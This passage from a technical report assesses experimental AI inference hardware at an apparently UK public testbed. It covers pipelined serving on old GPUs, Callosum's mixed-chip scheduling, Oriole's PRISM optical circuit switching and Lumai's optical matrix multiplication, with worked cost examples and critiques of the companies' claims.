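|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older GPUs | 40 | 12 | 470 | 2.4 kW | 28p |
| One H100 | 7 | 42 | 300 | 0.7 kW | 13p |
| Two H100s | 68 | 42 | 2,860 | 1.4 kW | 3p |

The old GPUs could produce tokens more cheaply than one H100, but probably not more cheaply than two. At £2 an hour, one H100 produces a million tokens for about £1.88, and the pipeline would be cheaper if each old GPU cost less than 40p an hour in total. A single H100 is short of memory, so adding a second makes room for nearly ten times as many users and cuts the cost to about 39p per million tokens. The old GPUs use 28p of electricity per million tokens. To match two H100s, each old GPU's purchase, server, floor space and repairs would have to cost no more than about 2p an hour.

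Electricity is a small part of the cost of a new rack, but it can determine whether an old one is worth running. The choice of commercial baseline matters even more, because the same eight GPUs look like good value or a waste of power depending on whether the Lab compares them with one H100 or two.

Adding more old GPUs helps only up to a point. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PipeMax*, give a formula for the average number of tokens of conversation that each batch can hold:

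tokens per batch = (*M* − *W* ÷ *n*) ÷ *T*

*M* is the memory of one GPU, *W* is the size of the whole model, *n* is the number of GPUs and *T* is the size of the KV cache for one token. In the example, this gives about 44,000 tokens, or five users with some room to spare. With unlimited GPUs, each would hold almost none of the weights, but a batch could still hold only about 98,000 tokens, or 12 users. A longer pipeline has more memory but also needs more groups to keep it full.

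Erdil argues more generally that there is usually no reason to use pipeline parallelism if data parallelism is available. In data parallelism, each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and serves its own users. Pipelining saves memory because the GPUs don't all store the same weights, but the saving is useful only for slow services. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes, so if it must generate more than about 41 tokens a second for each user, it can't read all its memory for each token, and freeing some of that memory doesn't help. This objection is weaker for Cluster 1 because a 16-gigabyte GPU can't hold a complete copy of a large model, and some customers don't need 41 tokens a second.

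### Experiments with pipelined serving

PipeMax, a serving system from Sun Yat-sen University, eases the shortage of GPU memory by moving KV caches to the server's ordinary memory. Each GPU in a pipeline works on only one group of users at a time, so the other groups' caches can stay in ordinary memory until shortly before the GPU needs them. PipeMax also does a long stretch of prefill before switching to decode, because frequent switching leaves GPUs in the pipeline idle.

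On a server with eight GPUs, Zhang and colleagues measured up to 2.51 times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and up to 1.42 and 1.38 times that of two systems other researchers had designed for high throughput. The tests covered offline work, such as extracting information from a large collection of documents, where nobody is waiting for a particular answer. The slow link between a GPU and the server's memory limits the method's throughput, because the GPU sits idle when a cache arrives late.

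Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate that commodity GPU servers are about three times as cost-effective as high-end ones with the same computing capability. Their example is the RTX 5090, a recent gaming GPU that is far more efficient than a V100, so the estimate supports using commodity GPUs in Cluster 1 more than it supports using old ones. The estimate also compares servers by computing capability, but decode depends more on memory.

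*TD-Pipe* (2025) similarly recommends pipelines for high-throughput work on GPUs without fast links. It doesn't recommend them as the first choice when users expect quick replies, because GPUs still sit idle at times when workloads are uneven and each token depends on the one before it.

Pipelines also work on larger systems. LMSYS's *Pipeline Parallelism in SGLang* (2026) reports 3.31 times the prefill throughput for the model DeepSeek-V3.1 after engineers added a four-stage pipeline to eight-way tensor parallelism on Nvidia's H20 GPUs. This took 32 GPUs instead of eight, so throughput per GPU fell to about 83 per cent of the baseline, which is good scaling for such a large system.

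Old and new GPUs can also share a pipeline. In *PPipe*, Kong, Xu and Hu studied models that analyse video and found that many layers ran about as fast on low-end GPUs as on high-end ones. An operator can give those layers to the low-end GPUs and keep the high-end ones for the rest. This approach may be less useful for language models, whose layers are mostly alike.

Cluster 1 would succeed if it served a current model for less per million tokens than the best commercial system then on sale, including electricity, servers and repairs. It would not need to match that system's speed, because its most likely market is overnight document processing, where a few tokens a second per document may be enough. The Lab should value the GPUs at their second-hand price, because an operator who gets them free learns little about what a second rack would cost. It should also run ordinary vLLM on the same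 GPUs to measure how much of any saving comes from the pipeline software, and run the rack for several months, since old equipment may break down more often.

### Giving each chip the work it does best

In Cluster 2, Callosum's software divides work among different kinds of accelerator. It can split the work by phase, with one chip handling prefill and another decode. It can also choose a model for each request, running small models on cheap chips and large models on more powerful ones. It can divide an agent's work more finely. An agent that books a trip might use one model to read a screenshot and another to compare prices, each on a different chip.

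Suppose chip A has plenty of arithmetic capacity and chip B has plenty of memory bandwidth. Both cost £2 an hour.

| Chip | Prefills per hour | Decodes per hour | Cost of one prefill | Cost of one decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | £0.02 | £0.10 |
| B | 25 | 80 | £0.08 | £0.025 |

A request needs one prefill and one decode. It costs £0.12 on A alone and £0.105 on B alone. If A does the prefill and B does the decode, it costs £0.045, excluding the cost of moving data and of any idle chip time.

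To avoid idle time, the operator needs four A chips for every five B chips, because each group can then handle 400 requests an hour. With one of each, B can finish only 80 requests an hour, so A is idle for a fifth of the time and the cost rises to £0.05.

A change in demand can do more damage. If answers become four times as long, B can decode only 20 an hour, and the pair costs £0.20 per request, compared with £0.18 for B alone. A scheduler that let A do some decoding when idle could reduce the pair's cost to about £0.17, but that is a small saving for the extra work of running two kinds of chip. The Lab therefore needs to test Cluster 2 with a changing mix of requests as well as the mix that suits its hardware.

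Moving the KV cache takes time too. The cache for an 8,000-token conversation in the 70-billion-weight model is 1.3 gigabytes, which takes about 0.42 seconds to cross a 25-gigabit network. If the second chip saves 10 milliseconds per token, the full answer arrives sooner only if it is longer than 42 tokens. A 100-gigabit network cuts the break-even point to about 11 tokens.

### Experiments with mixed hardware

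Real chips differ in the way the example assumes. *PDD* (2026) compared accelerators from several unnamed vendors with a system of eight H100s, using inputs of about 64,000 tokens, mostly already in the cache, and answers of 512 tokens. One vendor's system reached 56.7 per cent of the H100 system's throughput in prefill but 38.7 per cent in decode. Another reached 41.7 per cent in prefill and 56.4 per cent in decode. The two systems ran different versions of the Chinese model GLM, so the comparison between them is rough. A third kind of chip reached about 81 per cent of an H100's prefill throughput and was far better at decode.

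A chip that is slower than an H100 at both phases can still be worth using if it is cheap enough. The system with 56.7 per cent of the H100's prefill throughput would save money on prefill if it cost less than 56.7 per cent as much to own and run.

The best chip for each job is not always obvious. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes an earlier system, Splitwise, that used H100s for prefill and older A100s for decode. This makes sense because newer GPUs have improved more in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. But when *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) simulated a service with 100 requests a second, the cheapest arrangement used an A100 for prefill and H100s for decode. One A100 could do all the prefill, so most of the cost was in decode, where an H100 handled 2.5 times as many requests as an A100 for 1.82 times the price.

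In that simulation, separating the phases cut costs by 35 to 46 per cent. But a single A100 can do 100 prefills a second only if the prompts are short or the model is small, so coding agents with very long prompts might need a different arrangement. Moving the cache also delayed the first token. When that token had to arrive within 100 milliseconds, only running both phases on H100s worked.

*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated a wider range of GPUs, from the H100 down to the much older V100 and M60, with the same hourly budget for every arrangement. When inputs were a hundredth as long as outputs, separating prefill from decode improved performance for all eight models, by a factor of 1.18 to 2.50. When inputs were 100 times as long as outputs, it helped seven of the eight. When they were the same length, it helped only four, and the results ranged from 2.64 times the original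 performance down to a hundredth of it. Separating attention from the rest of each layer, without separating prefill from decode, didn't help any model at any ratio.

Experiments on real hardware are rarer. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) measured prefill on an A100 and decode on a GroqRack, a rack of chips that keep their data in very fast on-chip memory, and estimated the time needed to move the cache. The total time for a complete answer was shorter than on either system alone for most practical workloads, even over a 25-gigabit network. The combination was slower when the transfer took longer than the time saved in decode. The comparison covered only speed, and a full rack costs far more than an A100, so the result does not show that the combination is cheaper.

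*HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) went further and served a model on accelerators from different vendors with different kinds of memory. The vendors' chips store the KV cache in different formats, so its system, HMA-Serve, has to convert the cache when transferring it between them. Simulations tend to leave this problem out, but Cluster 2 will probably face it with every new kind of chip it adds.

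Commercial suppliers are already starting to combine different chips. Nvidia has announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that uses cheaper memory than the Rubin GPUs that do the decoding. In March 2026 it also announced the Vera Rubin POD, which combines several kinds of accelerator. A commercial system that mixes chips, even if one company makes them all, is therefore a better baseline for Cluster 2 than a rack of identical GPUs, which would be out of date.

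### What the scheduler has to know

A scheduler has to choose a chip for each request using the measured length of the prompt and an estimate of the answer's length. It also needs data on how fast each chip runs each model, how long the queues are, how much memory is free, and where any useful KV cache is. A chip that is twice as fast may still be the wrong choice if it has a long queue or if the cache is in another rack.

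When several models are available, the scheduler also has to estimate which of them can do the task. Suppose a small model costs 1p per attempt and a large one costs 10p. The software tries the small model first and uses the large one if the answer is wrong. If the small model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the average cost is 3p. If it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the average is 10.5p, so starting with the large model would be cheaper. This assumes the software can spot a wrong answer for free, which is often untrue outside tasks such as coding and mathematics.

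*INFRAMIND* (2026) studied this choice with five models of about 3 billion to 32 billion weights. At each step, its software weighed how capable a model was against how busy it was. The evaluation counted an answer as delivered only if it was correct and arrived within 300 seconds, which is a sensible measure for the Lab to copy. All five models ran on two identical Nvidia B200 GPUs, so combining different models does not require different chips. The Lab should therefore measure the effects of mixing models and mixing chips separately.

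### Callosum's results so far

Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg founded Callosum after meeting as doctoral students at Cambridge. The company claims that its technology doubles accuracy on complex agent tasks compared with an ordinary GPU system, finishes them seven times as fast and cuts the cost by 75 per cent (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*). The British government's Sovereign AI Unit bought a stake in Callosum in April 2026, its first equity investment. According to DCVC, one of Callosum's investors, ARIA also gave the company early funding but took no shares. A publicly funded testbed will therefore judge the technology of a company that the state partly owns, which is another reason to publish the full results.

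In *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence*, Bertagnoli (2026), an engineer at Callosum, gave some of the numbers behind the company's claims. Bertagnoli also said that ARIA had given Callosum a grant of 3 million (currency not stated) to run the UK's first cluster with different kinds of chip in one place.

One of Callosum's tests used OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about very long texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took about 2,000 seconds and cost about $3.75 per task. Callosum's system had a model search the text with short programs and pass the relevant parts to other models on other chips. With chips from Cerebras, the system was seven times cheaper and five times faster than GPT-5.2. With chips from SambaNova, it was 12 times cheaper and three times faster.

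These savings over GPT-5.2 are large, but the models differ as well as the chips. The gap between the Cerebras and SambaNova results may be a better guide to the effect of hardware. If both versions used the same models, switching chips changed cost and speed by a factor of about 1.7 each.

In another test, Callosum's agents had to navigate websites using images and video. A combination of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was three times faster and 3.7 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 alone. Much of the gain came from giving the small model easy jobs such as zooming in on part of an image. On those jobs alone, it was 11 times faster and 43 times cheaper. Callosum's engineers at first chose the model for such tasks by hand, but Bertagnoli said that software now estimates how hard a task is and predicts the best model and hardware for it. An operator with identical GPUs could also use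 a small model for simple work.

The Lab could separate the two effects by running the same tasks in four ways. The costs per completed task here are invented.

| | One kind of chip | Several kinds of chip |
|---|---|---|
| One model | £1.00 | £0.80 |
| Several models | £0.30 | £0.25 |

Callosum's full system does the work for a quarter of the cost, but an operator who already uses several models would save only 17 per cent by adding different chips, and might not think that worth the extra maintenance.

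### Would this be a new scaling law?

In June 2026, ARIA wrote that Callosum would use the Lab to establish a "new inference scaling law" and demonstrate that its approach improves cost and performance far more than "single-model approaches". This comparison is a problem because it credits Callosum's hardware with savings that come from using several models.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how one quantity changes as another grows, over a wide range. The best-known ones in AI predict how a model's errors fall as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. A law for inference might look like this:

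tasks completed per hour = *a* × (spending per hour)^*b*

If mixed hardware increases *a* by a third, the operator gets a third more work for the same money at every scale, which would be a valuable but ordinary efficiency gain. If it increases *b*, its advantage grows with the size of the system, which is closer to what people would expect from a new law. For separate requests, *b* is already close to 1, because twice as many racks can serve about twice as many users. There is more room to improve *b* on a single hard problem, where adding agents or reasoning for longer usually brings diminishing gains.

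Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) make Callosum's theoretical case in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*. They model workers, animal species, brain cells and computer chips as "agents", each with a range of skills around one speciality. Their principle is that any such system becomes more varied as its performance improves, up to a limit set by the variety of the work.

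Their scaling experiment simulated teams of 2 to 25 agents on a workload where two kinds of work were in high demand. The mixed team, with hardware suited to both kinds, was close to its best performance with four agents. The uniform team caught up at about 11 agents, and after that both teams levelled off at the same performance. On these numbers, mixed hardware can do the same work with fewer agents, but its advantage disappears as the system grows.

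The experiment's design also favoured the mixed team. Artis and colleagues placed the uniform hardware exactly halfway between the two peaks, more than three standard deviations from either, where there was almost no demand. GPUs fit that description poorly, because they handle both prefill and decode reasonably well. A fairer test would compare the mixed team with good general-purpose hardware, or with uniform hardware suited to the more common kind of work.

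In another of their simulations, six agents with uniform hardware scored about 0.69 out of 1, and six with hardware that matched the workload perfectly scored 0.94. When the researchers shifted each matched agent's hardware by about 3 per cent of the full range of skills, the score fell to 0.81, removing about half of the advantage. AI workloads can change within months, while an operator keeps its chips for years, so a real system would often have some mismatch.

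The simulations assume that each agent gets the work that suits it best. Artis and colleagues argue that variety is still better than uniformity when the system assigns work at random, much as an investor benefits from spreading money across several shares. Even if they are right, their argument does not show how much of the saving would remain with a mediocre scheduler. The simulations also leave out hardware prices and electricity bills, so the results cannot predict the cost of running a real cluster.

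To support a scaling law, Callosum would have to measure systems of several sizes, with different numbers of chip types, on several kinds of work. It could fit a formula to some of the results and publish a prediction for a larger system before the Lab builds it. A prediction that came close would be much better evidence than a single large saving.

Cluster 2 could succeed without producing a law. It would need to complete the same tasks, with the same models and accuracy, at a lower cost than both the best rack built from any one of its chip types and the best mixed system on the market. The saving would have to cover the cost of idle chips, data transfers and the engineers who maintain software for each kind of hardware. It would also have to persist if the workload changed after Callosum had tuned the system.

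## Cluster 3: switching data between chips with light

Clusters 1 and 2 rearrange a model's work among chips, while Cluster 3 changes the network that connects them. ARIA (2026) wants to learn whether optical circuit switching, which steers data along paths of light, can remove bottlenecks in complex AI systems. The Lab is testing the PRISM network from its partner Oriole Networks, which grew out of University College London (UCL) in 2023.

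Mixture-of-experts models put a heavy load on a network because they send tokens between chips in every layer. Suppose a model's experts are spread across 64 chips, and each token goes to eight experts. A chip handling one token for each of ten users makes 80 deliveries, and if the choices of expert are random, these go to about 45 of the other 63 chips. All 64 chips do this at once, in a pattern called all-to-all. All-to-all is a form of collective communication, in which a group of chips exchanges data in one operation. In another form, all-reduce, every chip contributes a partial result and receives the total.

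*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with five trillion weights and 128 layers, spread over 512 accelerators. Each accelerator takes part in four collective operations per layer and one at the end, or 513 for every decode step. With one user, two of the four operations in each layer carry only about 4 kilobytes and another carries 66 bytes. An 800-gigabit link can send 4 kilobytes in 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), far less than the delays along the way. If each operation took five microseconds, the 513 would take 2.6 milliseconds, and a user could get no more than about 390 tokens a second, however fast the chips were.

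Most data-centre networks use packet switching. The sender's network card cuts the data into packets and labels each with its destination. At every switch, a transceiver turns the light from the fibre into electrical signals, a chip reads the label, and the packet waits in a buffer if the port it needs is busy. Another transceiver turns the signals back into light. In a large cluster, a packet may cross three switches to reach another rack: one near the sender, one in the tier above and one near the receiver.

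Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra, one of the fastest electronic switches, adds about 250 nanoseconds of delay, according to Fierce Network's *Oriole Networks pushes pure photonic networking for AI data centers*. Three of them would add 750 nanoseconds even with no queues. If each of the 513 operations crossed three switches once, the total delay would be 0.38 milliseconds per token. That is 2 per cent of the time between tokens for a user receiving 50 tokens a second, but 19 per cent for one receiving 500. Faster switching is therefore most useful to services that promise very quick answers.

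### Setting up a path of light

An optical circuit switch sends the light itself towards the right destination. Ottino, Benjamin and Zervas (2022), in *RAMP*, describe the procedure, which in outline has four steps:

1. A chip asks to send data to another chip.
2. A controller reserves a path, a colour of light and a time slot that nobody else is using.
3. The hardware sets up the path. No data can cross it during this step.
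4. The data crosses as light, without conversion to electronics at the switch, and the hardware then changes the path for the next pair of chips.

The switch doesn't read labels or hold packets in a queue, which saves power and makes the delay predictable. But if two chips send to the same place at once, the switch can't delay one of the signals, because there is no practical way to store light. The controller has to prevent such conflicts.

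Optical links are a different technology, and most large AI clusters already use them. Nvidia and Broadcom now sell switches with co-packaged optics, which convert between light and electricity right beside the switching chip. According to Gazettabyte, an optical communications news site, this saves power and has improved reliability, but the switch still handles every packet electronically.

The time needed to change a path determines what an optical switch is good for. The share of time left for data is:

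useful share = hold time ÷ (hold time + switching time)

| Switching time | Path held for 100 nanoseconds | Path held for 100 microseconds | Path held for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.001% | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 25 microseconds | 0.4% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 100 nanoseconds | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10 nanoseconds | 91% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Ottino and colleagues report that switches with tiny moving mirrors take more than 10 milliseconds to change paths, which is acceptable if the path lasts an hour but too slow for a short burst of data. Oriole says PRISM switches in 10 nanoseconds and sends data in windows of 100 nanoseconds. Gazettabyte calls the overhead insignificant, but it would be about 9 per cent if the path changed after every window. The RAMP design had a stricter limit of 5 per cent. The 10-nanosecond figure is also in some doubt, because Gazettabyte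 reported in 2025 that PRISM's laser took 100 nanoseconds to change colour. Oriole may have improved the laser since then, or one of the accounts may be imprecise.

### How PRISM chooses a path

PRISM does its switching at the edge of the network. Each accelerator connects through a network card to a plug-in module called an XTR, which has a laser that can change colour quickly and can choose between outgoing fibres. A glass router in the middle of the network, which needs no power, sends each colour that arrives on a given fibre to a different exit, much as a prism would.

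For example, to reach node 12 in rack 7, the module would choose the fibre for rack 7, tune its laser to the colour for node 12, and send data during its assigned time slot. In the next slot, it could reach a different node by choosing another fibre and colour.

The design comes from more than a decade of research at UCL by George Zervas, Oriole's co-founder and chief technology officer, and his group. *PULSE* (Benjamin, Gerard and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design from the group and shows how a network can manage without buffers in the middle. Machines send requests to a scheduling chip in their rack before they need to transmit. The chip plans 120 nanoseconds of traffic at a time, divided into slots of 20 nanoseconds. Every 2.3 nanoseconds it picks another set of requests that don't conflict, so it gets through nearly 50 rounds per plan. Any request that fails waits for the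 next plan, and its data waits at the sender, so queues still form, but at the edge of the network.

RAMP does not use this scheduler for collective operations. What each chip will send, and to which other chips, is known in advance, so software can assign every transfer a fibre, colour and slot that avoid collisions. This suits training, where the pattern repeats. Zervas told Gazettabyte that inference with mixture-of-experts models is less predictable, because different tokens go to different experts, and that the network has to adapt within hundreds of nanoseconds. PRISM's network card therefore uses fixed plans where it can and schedules the remaining traffic as it arises.

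Regan, Oriole's chief executive, compares the 10 nanoseconds PRISM takes to change a path with the 250 nanoseconds a packet takes to get through a Tomahawk Ultra switch. These times measure different things, and a message on PRISM may also have to wait for a slot. In the PULSE simulations, the average delay was 0.7 to 1.2 microseconds, about as long as a packet would take to get through three Tomahawk Ultras with no queues.

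Short messages are another difficulty. Suppose 64 chips each have one 800-gigabit link, and each has to send data to the other 63. An optical network that gives every destination one 100-nanosecond window, enough for 10 kilobytes, plus 10 nanoseconds for switching, needs 6.9 microseconds. A packet network with three switches and no queues would deliver the same amount in about 7.1 microseconds. With 4-kilobyte messages, the packet network would need only about 3.3 microseconds, while the optical one would still need 6.9 because its windows would be more than half empty. PRISM's speed advantage depends on how much queues delay packets, and all-to-all traffic tends to cause queues.

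### Laboratory measurements and simulations

The measured results from the university work are mostly about components. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an optical amplifier, used as a gate for light, switched in 0.115 nanoseconds. Lasers took longer to change colour. In tests of transmitters and receivers that could use 89 colours, 67 per cent of the changes finished within 20 nanoseconds. One remedy is to use two lasers in turn, so that one changes colour while the other transmits. Ottino and colleagues cite a later demonstration of this method that switched among 122 colours in less than a nanosecond. *Optimal Control of SOAs with Artificial Intelligence for Sub-Nanosecond Optical Switching* (2020) found that light from a fast gate overshoots and oscillates after a switch, which can cancel the gain in speed unless engineers shape the electrical signal carefully.

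In simulations of complete networks, PULSE reached up to 93 per cent of its maximum throughput. RAMP, also simulated, completed collective operations 7.6 to 171 times as fast as the best conventional alternatives, and cut the training time of Megatron, a large language model, by a factor of 1.3 to 16. But RAMP gives each machine 12.8 terabits a second, 16 times as much as PRISM's 800-gigabit network card, so the Lab's cluster should not be expected to match those speed-ups.

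Oriole's best-known figure, an 81 per cent cut in the power used by the core of the network, appeared in Oriole Networks' white paper *PRISM* (2025), which predates the Lab. The figure compares a 32,000-node PRISM design with a conventional reference design. The saving comes from removing switches and their transceivers. Gazettabyte reported that, in a smaller example of about 8,000 GPUs, PRISM would eliminate 192 electronic switches and 60 per cent of the transceivers.

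If the core of the network used 10 of a cluster's 100 kilowatts, an 81 per cent cut would save about 8. PRISM also needs tunable lasers, programmable network cards and scheduling hardware, which use power.

### The work with AMD

AMD is supplying GPUs, CPUs and engineering help for the cluster. ARIA said the cluster's purpose was to validate PRISM's performance and how well it fits with other equipment. In June 2026, *Oriole deploys first pure photonic AI network, claims 81% cut* (Stan, 2026) reported that the deployment was under way. The company's own announcement that day, *Oriole to Deploy World’s First AI System with Pure Photonic Network* (Oriole Networks, 2026), said only that Oriole was "set to deploy" the network. Regan said that the joint work had moved to a system ten times larger and that data already proved it was improving performance. Oriole published neither the data nor the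 number of GPUs.

The announcement also claimed that PRISM cuts the time GPUs spend idle from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If that held for the Lab's workloads, the same GPUs would do about 2.5 times as much work, which would be easy to check. The 60 per cent figure probably comes from an older source. Oriole's white paper put network delays at 40 to 60 per cent of training time with about 128 machines, and Ottino and colleagues had cited the same range from earlier research on training. A faster network can't shorten the time GPUs spend waiting for their own memory during decode.

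The size of the test is a bigger problem. Oriole accepts in its white paper that electronic networks work efficiently for closely connected groups of up to 72 devices. PRISM's main advantage is that it removes the tiers of switches that larger clusters need, but the Lab's usual unit is a single rack. Oriole could use one rack to show that PRISM works reliably and to measure its delay and power use. To show the benefit of removing these tiers, it would need many racks, or a simulation that correctly predicts the first rack's results.

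The Lab could repeat its tests with the same AMD GPUs on a current electronic network. Gazettabyte expected PRISM to go on sale from 2027, so the Lab has a chance to publish results before most customers have to decide whether to buy it. Oriole is working on a successor, PRISM Ultra, for up to a million accelerators. At that size, the network would not be fully optical, because data travelling between groups would pass through electronics in an intermediate accelerator.

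### Would slower optical switches do?

Google has used optical circuit switches in its data centres for years. *Mission Apollo* (2022) presents this as probably the first large-scale deployment. Google replaced the top tier of electronic switches with optical ones, saving power and money. It also uses optical switches to connect its own AI chips, called TPUs, in arrangements that suit each job. These switches use mirrors and have 136 ports, according to *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026). They are far too slow to change paths for each message, but Google can leave the paths in place while a job runs. The components maker Lumentum also offers an optical switch, the R300, for linking GPUs.

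Thürmer and colleagues argue that decode can use the same approach. The experts change from token to token, but common serving software already has every chip in a group exchange data with every other chip at each step. The choice of experts changes how much useful data each message carries, but the software pads the messages to fixed sizes. An operator could therefore set the optical paths just once, when it installs the model.

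The limit is the number of ports on each chip, since a chip can have a permanent path only to a few others. Other messages have to pass through intermediate chips. The time for a collective operation is roughly:

time = (number of stages × delay per stage) + (data ÷ bandwidth)

An extra port can add either a shortcut, which reduces the number of stages, or a second path to the same neighbour, which increases bandwidth. For example, 16 chips with four ports each can form a four-dimensional cube, in which a message needs up to four hops. Giving each chip a fifth port that links it to the opposite corner cuts the maximum to two.

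In simulations with models of up to five trillion weights, Thürmer and colleagues found that fixed optical paths raised interactivity by up to 65 per cent and energy efficiency by up to 119 per cent. The comparison was with electronic networks whose upper tier had a quarter of the bandwidth of the tier below, so a better electronic network would narrow the gap. Most of the team works for Salience Labs, an Oxford company that makes optical switches, and two members work for Nvidia. Even so, if fixed paths are good enough for decode, customers have less reason to pay Oriole for switching in nanoseconds. Oriole's case is stronger when a cluster serves many models whose traffic keeps changing, or when padding wastes a lot of bandwidth.

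AMD has an interest in both companies' approaches. Its venture arm and the British Business Bank, which the UK government owns, both joined a $125 million funding round that Salience Labs (2026) announced in October. Public money therefore now supports two rival ways of switching with light. If the Lab compared PRISM only with electronic switches, it would leave out PRISM's most similar competitor.

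Electronic networks are improving too. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can switch 102.4 terabits a second. Semiconductor Engineering's *All AI data center interconnects will be optical within 5 years* predicts that Nvidia will start using co-packaged optics for its fastest links between GPUs in 2027 or 2028. Some electronic switches can also do part of a collective operation. *INC-MoE* (2026) explains how a switch can copy one message to many chips, or add up incoming results and pass on the total. PRISM's glass router can't do the addition, so the network cards or the GPUs have to do it.

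### Timing, faults and software

A receiver has to know exactly when each bit begins. Conventional optical equipment has to find the timing again whenever the path changes, which can take milliseconds and would make a 10-nanosecond switch pointless. PULSE needed its machines' clocks to match to within about 100 trillionths of a second, during which light travels about 2 centimetres along a fibre. Oriole claims that PRISM keeps its timing through every switch, but Gazettabyte noted that the company had not disclosed how. The Lab could test the claim without knowing the method, by counting errors in the first bits after each change of path.

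Scheduling also gets harder as more machines compete for slots. Oriole addresses this with controller cards that can change the paths in less than a microsecond and have backups. The hardest test would be a sudden rush of tokens to a few popular experts. The receiving chips' links would be full on any network, so the Lab would need to check whether PRISM could keep the rest of the traffic moving.

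The university designs handled faults differently. In PULSE, the failure of one transceiver could cut a machine off from a whole rack. RAMP gives each pair of machines several routes, so a failure reduces capacity without breaking the connection, and Oriole promises the same for PRISM. A glass router has few ways to fail, but it can't count errors as an electronic switch does, so faults may be harder to locate. A laser that drifted to the wrong colour could also send its data to the wrong machine and spoil another transmission. A reader commenting on IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs* (2026) listed monitoring and fault isolation among the problems that have held back all-optical networks since the late 1990s, and argued that operators have usually done better with a mix of optics and electronics.

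AI programs normally use a network through a library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or AMD's RCCL, that carries out collective operations. Oriole is writing plug-ins that connect these libraries to PRISM, and it offers a gateway to ordinary Ethernet networks so that customers can install PRISM in one part of a data centre. The largest cloud companies may be harder to win over because they use their own protocols, and Zervas expects to have to work with each of them. For smaller customers, the Lab could start with an unmodified serving program such as vLLM and publish a list of everything its engineers had to change to make it run on the cluster.

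## Cluster 4: computing with light

Cluster 4 uses light to do arithmetic, whereas Cluster 3 uses it to carry data between chips. The Lab's partner for this cluster is Lumai, which grew out of optics research at the University of Oxford in 2021. Lumai's Iris servers multiply numbers with beams of light, and ordinary chips do the rest of an AI model's computation.

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying a vector, the list of numbers that represents a token, by a matrix of weights. Each number in the result comes from multiplying the weights in one row of the matrix by the matching numbers in the vector and adding the products.

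### Multiplying with brightness

An optical layout from the 1970s, the Stanford multiplier, does the whole calculation in one pass of light. Spall, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Fully reconfigurable coherent optical vector-matrix multiplication*, describe how it works:

1. A line of light sources represents the vector. The larger the number, the brighter the source.
2. Lenses spread the light from each source over one column of a modulator, a panel whose pixels each let through a chosen fraction of the light.
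3. Each pixel represents a weight. The light that leaves it has the brightness of the source multiplied by that fraction.
4. More lenses gather the light from each row of pixels onto a detector, which measures the total.

Suppose the vector is (1, 0.5) and the panel has four pixels.

| | Pixel under source 1 (brightness 1) | Pixel under source 2 (brightness 0.5) | Total at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
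| Row 1 | lets through 0.8, giving 0.8 | lets through 0.4, giving 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Row 2 | lets through 0.1, giving 0.1 | lets through 0.7, giving 0.35 | 0.45 |

Many weights are negative, but brightness can't be. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) solve this in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* by shifting and rescaling the numbers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, software can add 1 to each and halve the result, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1. The software then doubles the detector's reading and subtracts the sum of the inputs to recover the true answer.

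The pixels in the table could therefore stand for the weights 0.6 and −0.2 in row 1, and −0.8 and 0.4 in row 2. The inputs add up to 1.5, which an extra row of clear pixels can measure. Row 1 gives 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and row 2 gives 2 × 0.45 − 1.5 = −0.6, which are the correct answers. One extra row is enough for a matrix of any size. Negative inputs need a similar correction, part of which software can calculate in advance because the weights stay fixed.

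However, the subtraction magnifies errors. If the first detector reads 1.01 instead of 1.0, a 1 per cent error, the answer becomes 0.52 instead of 0.5, a 4 per cent error.

Spall and colleagues avoided the subtraction by using laser light and storing numbers in its electric field, which can be positive or negative. Their experiment, published in *Optics Letters*, handled matrices of up to 56 by 56. At that size, the typical error was 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the correct answers mostly lay close to zero, so the error was about a tenth of their typical spread. Spall is now Lumai's chief technology officer, and his co-author Xianxin Guo is its chief executive. The paper is evidence of their expertise, but it did not test Iris, which, according to Photonics Online, represents numbers by brightness.

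Light's main advantages for computing are that many beams can work side by side and that lenses use almost no energy. Its speed has little to do with the appeal, because electrical signals already cross a chip at about a fifth of the speed of light, as McMahon (2023) points out in *The physics of optical computing*. Wang and colleagues used a phone screen as their light source and performed 505,521 multiplications in a single pass. Their system recognised handwritten digits with about 99 per cent accuracy. Each image needed 89,400 multiplications, and the light detected for all of them carried roughly as much energy as an electronic processor uses for one.

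### What stays electronic

That comparison includes only the energy of the light. Wang and colleagues calculated that their detector would have used about 258 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for each addition, even at full speed. A good digital chip needs only about 100 femtojoules for a multiplication and an addition together. The researchers estimated that a better design could bring the whole system down to 0.1 femtojoules.

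An optical server still needs electronics. There is no practical optical memory, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the weights and the KV cache stay in electronic memory. Electronics also handle the nonlinear steps, which do more than multiply and add, such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions. *Green Light* (2026) says these steps make digital conversion unavoidable, so the server has to turn digital numbers into brightness, read the results and turn them back into digital numbers many times in every pass through the model.

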